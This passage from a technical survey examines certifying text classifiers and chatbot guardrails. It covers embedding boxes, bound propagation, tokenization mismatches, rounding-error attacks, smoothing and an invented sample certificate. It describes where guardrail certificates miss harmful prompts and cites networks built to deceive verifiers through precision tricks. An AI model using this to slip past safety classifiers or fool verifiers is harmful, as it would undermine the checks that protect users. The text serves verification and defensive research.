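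Casadio and colleagues therefore propose a measure called embedding error, the share of boxes that contain the vector of at least one sentence from the other class. To estimate it, they alter the questions that should not trigger the classifier and check whether the resulting vectors fall inside the boxes. The highest embedding error was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 boxes, on the chatbot task. For that classifier, 101 of 40,270 altered questions from the other class fell inside proved boxes, including variants of "Are you a chump?" On the medical task, none of 12,709 did.

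Two features of the measure keep these numbers low. Casadio and colleagues count errors only in proved boxes but divide by all boxes. Since Marabou proved 21.89% of the boxes in that experiment, the three errors amount to about 0.4% of the proved ones. The measure also takes its test sentences only from the other class, so it misses sentences from the right class whose meaning changed when they were reworded. The annotators found many such rewordings, and each one lies in a box by construction.

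One remedy is to drop a variant if the cosine of the angle between its vector and the original's is 0.6 or less. This filter removed about a third of Vicuna's rewordings of the chatbot questions and made the boxes easier to prove:

| Task | Training and boxes | Boxes proved (%) | Altered questions inside proved boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Ordinary training | 2.56 | 2.85 |
| Chatbot | Adversarial training | 15.92 | 19.00 |
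| Chatbot | Adversarial training, filtered variants | 21.89 | 21.65 |
| Medical | Ordinary training | 58.71 | 58.82 |
| Medical | Adversarial training | 70.61 | 70.05 |
| Medical | Adversarial training, filtered variants | 73.47 | 70.60 |

The filter relies on the same encoder whose mistakes it is meant to catch, so if the encoder puts a sentence with a different meaning close to the original, the filter keeps it. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity scores are far more favorable than their annotators' judgments.

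The last column counts only proved boxes, but it is weak evidence about unseen paraphrases. It is based on 44,013 chatbot sentences and 15,530 medical sentences, exactly the numbers of variants the program generated to draw the boxes. If these are the same sentences, each unfiltered one automatically lies in its own box, so the two columns have to be close, as they are.

The encoder also makes a large difference, and a more capable one does not necessarily make verification easier. With sentence encoders based on GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou could verify only 20.19% and 24.92% of the medical boxes after adversarial training, because these encoders spread the variants over far larger boxes.

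### A formula for the last layer of a guardrail

Kezins and colleagues apply the same idea to guardrail classifiers, which decide whether a message to or from a chatbot is harmful. They trained three, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew regions in the space of the last hidden state, just before the final layer. This layer computes a single score,

f(x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

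and the classifier flags the message if f(x) is above a threshold τ.

No general verifier is necessary for such a layer. Since σ is increasing, f is lowest where w·x + b is lowest, and the interval rule for affine operations finds that minimum exactly. On a box with limits ℓᵢ and uᵢ, the worst-case point takes ℓᵢ wherever wᵢ is positive or zero and uᵢ wherever it is negative. The lowest value before σ is

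z_min = Σ min(wᵢℓᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

and the classifier flags every point in the box exactly when σ(z_min) is above τ. In the square from the rotation example, z_min is 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the lowest score is 0.18 and the box fails at a threshold of 0.5.

Kezins and colleagues also rotate the box to fit the prompts. They apply the same rotation to w, which leaves the scores unchanged. For each model they tried a single box around 10,000 harmful prompts from Toxigen, a data set of machine-generated hate speech, and several smaller boxes around clusters of those prompts. Every configuration contained a point that the classifier would let through, at both thresholds they tested. They report one result per configuration, so when a configuration had several boxes, at least one must have failed, but the others may have passed.

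### Why the single boxes had to fail

Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts from which they had drawn the boxes. Some scored far below both thresholds:

| Model | Threshold that best separates the classes | Lower, cautious threshold | Lowest score of a prompt used to draw the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

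The single box contains all 10,000 vectors, so its lowest score can't be higher than the lowest prompt score. Running the classifier on the prompts is therefore enough to show that the box fails, without using the formula. The same test doesn't necessarily show that the smaller boxes fail, because the clustering method can leave outlying prompts out of every cluster.

Kezins and colleagues treat the low-scoring prompts as confirmation that the failures are real and not a result of boxes that are too large. The prompts do show that the classifiers miss harmful text, but the worst-case point of the box may combine coordinates from thousands of prompts and match no text. They acknowledge that nobody can turn such a point back into a prompt, because one vector compresses the whole text. A developer who wants to repair the classifier learns more from the low-scoring prompts than from the worst-case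 point.

If the last layer is linear, the convex hull of the prompts can be used to distinguish the two kinds of failure. As with word lists, if every prompt is above the threshold, so is the whole hull, and a box that fails must do so at a point outside it. Removing the prompts that the classifier misses and redrawing the boxes would show how much of the failure remains. Kezins and colleagues don't report that test.

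The cautious threshold is the lowest score among 100 harmful test prompts, so it catches all 100 by definition. The lowest scores in the larger set are below it for all three models, so it is less cautious than it sounds.

### How many new prompts land in the box

To measure how well the regions cover harmful text, Kezins and colleagues drew them from 9,900 prompts and tested them on 100 other harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The single box for GPT-2 held 83% of the harmful prompts, but its precision was 56%, so it also held many of the harmless ones. If the classifier had passed on this box, the proof would have shown that it flags those harmless prompts too. For Llama, the single box held 23% of the new harmful prompts, and several smaller boxes held at most 28%.

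Kezins and colleagues suggest that the larger model scatters harmful prompts over a wider area. The number of coordinates may account for much of the difference. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the 9,900 in the sample, the chance that it falls outside their range in a given coordinate is about 2 in 9,901. A standard GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. If the coordinates were independent, a new prompt would fall within the range in every coordinate about 86% of the time for GPT-2 and 44% for Llama. Rotating the axes to fit the sample should lower both figures, because the tightest directions fit the sample better than they fit new prompts. Kezins and colleagues list high dimensionality among the limits of their method.

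### Replacing the box with a probability distribution

Their second kind of region is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful prompts' vectors. Component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so before σ, the scores in that component have mean m_c = w·μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀΣ_c w. The share of the mixture that the classifier flags is

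Σ π_c Φ((m_c − t)/s_c), with t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This share describes the fitted distribution. It says nothing definite about any particular prompt, so it is not a certificate in the sense used for boxes.

At the better-separating threshold, Kezins and colleagues compute 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. They report that, at the same threshold, the GPT-2 classifier actually caught 85% of the 100 harmful test prompts, the Llama classifier 100% and the BERT classifier 86%.

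For BERT, the 31-point gap is far too large to be due to chance in drawing 100 prompts. Either the fitted Gaussian misrepresents the scores, or the 100 test prompts differ from the 10,000. The share of the 10,000 that the classifier catches would show which explanation is right. Computing it takes no more work than finding the lowest score, but the paper reports only the lowest score.

The BERT figure rises from 55% at the first threshold to 100% at the cautious one. The BERT mixture has a single component, so at 55% its centre is only about an eighth of a standard deviation above the first threshold, and a small change in the threshold moves a large part of the distribution from one side to the other. The 100% must be rounded, because a Gaussian always has some probability below any threshold. For example, the prompt that BERT scored at 0.070 is below the cautious threshold of 0.13.

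### What a proved box adds for a new message

Checking whether a new message's vector lies in a verified box takes one encoder pass and a comparison per coordinate. But once the vector is known, running the small classifier takes almost no extra time and gives the label directly. For the guardrails, the classifier only computes one weighted sum.

Casadio and colleagues propose placing a verified classifier in front of a chatbot to send questions about medicine or the chatbot's identity to a fixed, rule-based reply. They suggest using the verified boxes together with the classifier's own label, so that the classifier can catch questions outside the boxes. But adding the boxes can't change any decision, because the classifier already gives the required label to everything inside a verified box.

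The proof is still stronger than a test on a finite list of messages, because it covers every message that falls in the box, including messages nobody has written yet. Developers can also use such proofs to compare training methods, as the results for adversarial training show. The amount of protection depends on how many real messages fall in proved boxes, and neither study measures that on messages from users.

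Casadio and colleagues reply that no encoder can be perfect, because nobody can compute exactly whether two sentences mean the same thing. They want researchers to report the share of captured sentences and the embedding error alongside every share of proved boxes. They also point out that images have the same problem, since a large enough ball around a photograph contains images that no longer look like it.

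Kezins and colleagues state that their regions cover only the kinds of harm in the sample, so a set of toxic prompts yields no certificate about self-harm or weapons. They also describe a proof through the whole model as an open problem. For a listed set of variants, such a proof would have to show that the encoder maps every variant into the box, either by bounding its outputs or by running it on each variant.

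## Checking a certificate before relying on it

A certificate is a proof about one exact calculation, in which given weights turn given token ids (the numbers that identify tokens) into class scores. A running system can depart from that calculation in several places, and the proof then doesn't cover it. The recipient of a certificate can test for the common departures without redoing the proof. The first check is whether the token ids match, because the other checks are pointless if the classifier reads different tokens.

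### Compare the token ids

Many classifiers accept text rather than token ids, so the system joins the decoder's tokens into a string, and the classifier's tokenizer splits that string into tokens again. If the two models have different vocabularies, the certificate has to cover the classifier's token ids.

The token ids can change even when both models share a vocabulary. A vocabulary of word pieces contains both long tokens and their parts, so most strings can be split into tokens in several ways. The tokenizer always picks the same split for a given string, but a decoder can emit any of them. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of a model that emits "no" and "body" as two tokens. The tokenizer turns the resulting text, "nobody", into a single token. The classifier then looks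 up a different embedding, and every later token moves one position earlier, so a proof about the two-token version doesn't cover this input.

Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths with three language models. The table gives the share of texts whose ids changed after decoding and re-encoding:

| Model and language | 25 tokens (%) | 100 tokens (%) | 200 tokens (%) | 400 tokens (%) |
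|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, English | 3.9 | 17.7 | 33.6 | 53.0 |
| Swallow-7b, Japanese | 3.9 | 9.6 | 15.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7b, Chinese | 8.7 | 18.1 | 39.4 | 66.4 |

Fewer than 0.6% of the tokens were inconsistent at any length, but a single changed token is enough to take a text outside the certified set.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found much lower rates. They drew 2,048 completions from each of four models in three settings. Up to 5.2% of the completions changed with Qwen2.5-0.5B on school maths problems, and at most 0.39% changed in every other case. Their completions were answers to arithmetic problems, and they excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, which probably explains part of the difference. Both studies drew tokens at random. A decoder that always emits the top-scoring token should produce unusual splits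 less often, but neither study measured this.

The check decodes the ids, re-encodes the string and compares the two lists id by id. Comparing lengths is not enough. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a watermarking method for generated text that accepts a new token if the sequence keeps its length after decoding and re-encoding. But of the 274 differing stretches that Dong and Qin found, 65, or nearly a quarter, had the same number of tokens before and after, as when "H" and "AVING" become "HAV" and "ING", so a length check would miss them. The comparison should also use the finished text, because Yan and Murawaki found that for Qwen2.5-7b, about 88% of the tokens that caused a mismatch when the model emitted them no longer did so at the end.

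Truncation can cause problems in both the classifier and the decoder. If the classifier reads at most 512 tokens, a proof about 600 positions describes an input that it never receives. One symptom is that changing the last word leaves every score exactly the same. A decoder that stops at a length limit can also stop in the middle of a character, because many characters take several bytes and a token may hold only some of them. Three of Dong and Qin's completions ended this way. The decoded string then shows a replacement symbol both before and after re-encoding, so only comparing the bytes reveals the problem.

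Special tokens, such as the markers for the start of a text or the end of a turn, need a separate check. The proof has to include any markers that the classifier adds around the text. Text can also turn into markers by accident. Three Llama completions in Dong and Qin's data spelled out a marker in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding converted the spelling into the marker itself. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes the reverse, where a real marker leaked into the text and became ordinary tokens. How the system calls the tokenizer determines which of the two happens.

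The simplest fix is to pass the decoder's token ids straight to the classifier. If the system can only pass text, it can re-encode each output and withhold the certificate whenever the ids have changed.

### Sample the latent region

The next check is whether the decoder's outputs stay inside the certified set. A reader can test this by drawing latent vectors from the region, decoding them, and looking up each emitted token in the list of reachable tokens for its position. A single token outside its list shows that containment fails. The usual causes are a verifier that loaded older weights, a region with the wrong centre or scale, and a decoding rule that the proof left out, such as a penalty on repeated words.

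A certificate built on soft tokens fails this check on the first decoded text if the tester compares embeddings. In the two-token example, that text has an embedding of −1 or 1, outside the certified interval of −0.462 to 0.462. For regions around sentence embeddings, where no decoder is involved, the equivalent check is whether a new message's vector lies in the region.

Passing the check doesn't prove containment. If 10,000 random vectors produce no violation, then with 95% confidence violations occupy less than about 0.03% of the region, but an attacker would search for them.

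Random samples are also poor at finding extremes in many dimensions. Suppose a token's score is the sum of 128 latent coordinates, each between −1 and 1. The score can reach 128, but the highest of 10,000 uniform samples will typically be about 25. Two additions make the test stronger:

- Record every token's score, and compare it with the limits that the verifier computed. A score outside its limits exposes an error even if the emitted tokens are all on their lists.
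- Start from some of the samples and follow derivatives towards vectors that raise an excluded token's score above the others. If the search succeeds, decoding the vector confirms the violation.

### Separate real failures from false alarms

When a verifier fails to certify a classifier, searching the actual token sequences can show whether the failure is real. It is real if the search finds a mislabelled sequence and a latent vector that decodes to it. It is a false alarm if the tester has run every sequence on the lists and the classifier labels them all correctly. If the search finds a mislabelled sequence but nobody can find a latent vector that decodes to it, it is still unclear whether the failure is real, because the lists can include combinations that the decoder never emits.

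Certified accuracy should always appear next to accuracy under search, since the true figure lies between them. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, report both, and for small changes they also report the truth. Their classifiers read text one character at a time, and an attacker may insert, delete or replace characters. For a single edit, they ran every variant. The table shows one of their three versions of each classifier:

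| Data set | Unaltered texts (%) | Under search (%) | Under exhaustive checking (%) | Certified by IBP (%) | Certified by their method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 |
| SST-2 | 69.95 | 48.81 | 48.78 | 16.06 | 14.57 |
| IMDB | 60.60 | 46.87 | 46.73 | 37.57 | 8.67 |

The search program, Charmer, came within 0.14 points of the exhaustive result on all three data sets. Nearly all of the gap between search and certificate therefore comes from false alarms, which are robust texts that a method fails to certify. On AG News, these make up about 23% of texts for the paper's own method and 33% for IBP. With two edits, exhaustive checking took too long. On AG News, the search left 46.47% of texts correctly classified and the paper's method certified 13.93%, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

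Comparing the two numbers also tests the certificates. If the certificates are correct, certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under search on the same inputs. If a search finds a mislabelled text within the set a certificate covers, that certificate is wrong, and the cause must be one of the errors in this section or a bug in the verifier.

### Look for rounding error

The bounds in a proof apply to real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

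Rounding errors have invalidated guarantees for image classifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, using MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter its label. Then they took the permitted variant with the lowest margin and randomly changed its pixels by at most 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the running network gave a different label, although the verifier had certified that no such image existed. They found such images for each of five implementations of the same network's convolutions.

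The attack depends on a margin close to zero, so a certificate whose lowest score is 0.2 is much safer from it than one whose lowest score is 0.000001. But a large margin doesn't protect against a network built to deceive the verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a neuron in a digit classifier that computes a sum like the one above, so that a change in precision changes the neuron's output and triggers wrong labels. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the verifiers they tested detected the precision trick. Another of their networks reacts to the order of additions, and its accuracy on one graphics card setup went from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size rose from one image to ten.

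Szász and colleagues prove that IBP's limits hold for the running network if the system always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses that order, precision and rounding. A certificate should therefore name the precision, hardware, library version and batch size. A recipient can recompute the bounds in 64-bit arithmetic and run sample inputs through the deployed classifier. Rounding problems appear as a lower limit that changes sign in the recomputation or a score that falls outside its limits. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc fixes don't restore a guarantee, so these tests can catch accidental errors but not sabotage. If the network comes from an untrusted source, running every variant on the deployed system is safer.

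### When enumeration is better

Enumeration doesn't rely on a region of embedding space, so it raises no false alarms. It also settles the earlier checks, as long as the test runs each text through the deployed tokenizer and classifier in the same setting as real inputs. The lists of typos and synonyms in earlier sections are short enough to enumerate easily.

Enumeration remains practical for tens of thousands of variants. Allowing any single character edit gives up to 85,686 variants of an AG News text, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked them in 15 to 29 seconds per text on average. IBP took slightly longer because it had to run the first part of the network on each variant to compute a box, so there is no reason to use IBP on these classifiers for one edit. A second edit roughly squares the number of variants, which makes enumeration impractical.

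### Randomised smoothing over words

Smoothing remains an option for large models that nobody can bound. *CluCERT* takes a majority vote over 1,000 altered copies of each text, each of which keeps s of the text's n words, chosen at random.

Suppose an attacker changes d words. If none of them is among the s kept words, the vote should be unaffected. The probability that at least one is among them is

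Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. No class's vote share can move by more than Δ. With 20 words of which 4 stay, two changes give Δ = 0.368. A label with 90% of the votes in a two-class task keeps at least 53%, so it still wins. Three changes give Δ = 0.509, and even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

The vote share is an estimate. If all 1,000 answers agree, the true share is at least 99.6% with 95% confidence. At this confidence level, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

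With only query access to GPT-3.5, *CluCERT* reports an average certified radius of 1.58 changed words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on maths problems. An earlier method that leaves the masked words blank got 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. *CluCERT* produced the altered texts in about a seventh of the time a rival method needed, because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model.

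However, these radii are less well justified than the formula. The argument requires the filled-in words to depend only on the kept words, but *CluCERT* fills each gap with a synonym of the word it removed, so an attacker who changes that word can change the synonym too. The method also multiplies Δ by a factor γ, which it estimates from the vote share by assuming independence, rather than bounding it. Because it first shortens each text to its most important words, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, not to what the user typed. Leaving the gaps blank, setting γ to 1 and skipping the shortening would avoid these problems, but the certified radii would probably be smaller.

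### Lipschitz bounds in edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute an upper bound G on how much one edit can change the gap between two class scores. The certified radius is the gap divided by G, rounded down. A gap of 2.7 with G = 1 certifies two edits.

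They obtain G by multiplying one factor per layer. The factor for the embeddings is the greater of the length of the longest embedding and the largest distance between two embeddings, because an insertion or deletion adds or removes a whole vector and a replacement swaps one for another. During training, they rescale every layer so that G is at most 1.

With the constraint, a certificate takes a single pass and less than 0.02 seconds, and it covers changes in length, which IBP cannot handle directly. However, the constraint lowered accuracy on held-out SST-2 sentences from 87.2% to 66.6%. Certified accuracy drops quickly with distance, and fewer than 2% of SST-2 sentences had a certificate for two edits.

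The networks have one convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that transformers can't be certified this way yet, because no finite G exists for standard attention and a tokenizer can turn one edit into several changed tokens. An advantage of reading single characters is that each string has only one encoding, which the token round trip can't alter.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost per text | Models tested |
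|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on a continuous region | Proof for every text in the region, with false alarms | Two passes with IBP | Small networks, including shallow transformers |
| Enumeration | Exact for the listed texts | One run per text; 15 to 29 seconds for one edit on AG News | Any classifier, if the list is short |
| Smoothing (*CluCERT*) | Covers the voting classifier, with up to a 5% chance of error and further assumptions | 1,000 model calls | GPT-3.5 |
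| Edit-distance bound (Abad Rocamora and colleagues) | Proof for every text within the radius, with many false alarms | One pass | One convolutional layer |

### A sample report

Everything in this report is invented, including the system, the text and the numbers. It concerns a sentiment classifier behind a one-pass decoder.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original text | "A heartfelt, funny film with a superb cast." |
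| Latent region | Box of 128 coordinates, 0.05 either side of the text's latent vector |
| Claim | The classifier labels every text that the decoder emits from this box positive |
| Reachable tokens | 11 positions, of which 7 have one token. The others allow "felt" or "warming"; "funny" or "witty"; "film" or "movie"; "superb", "great" or "fine". This gives 24 sequences |
| Token ids | The classifier receives the decoder's ids directly. Re-encoding would change 12 of the 24 sequences, because "heart" and "felt" merge into one token |
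| Length and special tokens | No truncation; the proof includes the start and end markers |
| Sampling test | 100,000 latent vectors gave 9 different sequences, with no token outside its list and no score outside its limits. 1,000 derivative searches found no violation |
| Proof on the convex hulls | Failed, with a lowest score of −0.12 |
| Search of the real sequences | All 24 are positive, with a lowest score of 0.41, so the failed proof was a false alarm |
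| Basis of the certificate | Enumeration of the 24 sequences |
| Rounding | Score limits in 64-bit arithmetic, rounded outwards. The closest excluded token missed its list by 0.08; 32-bit and 64-bit decoder scores differed by at most 0.00003. The 24 runs used the deployed classifier at batch size 1 |
| Same classifier on 500 test texts | 88.4% correct, 74.2% correct under search, 61.6% certified |
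| Not covered | Paraphrases that the decoder does not emit from this box, random sampling of tokens, and any later version of either model |
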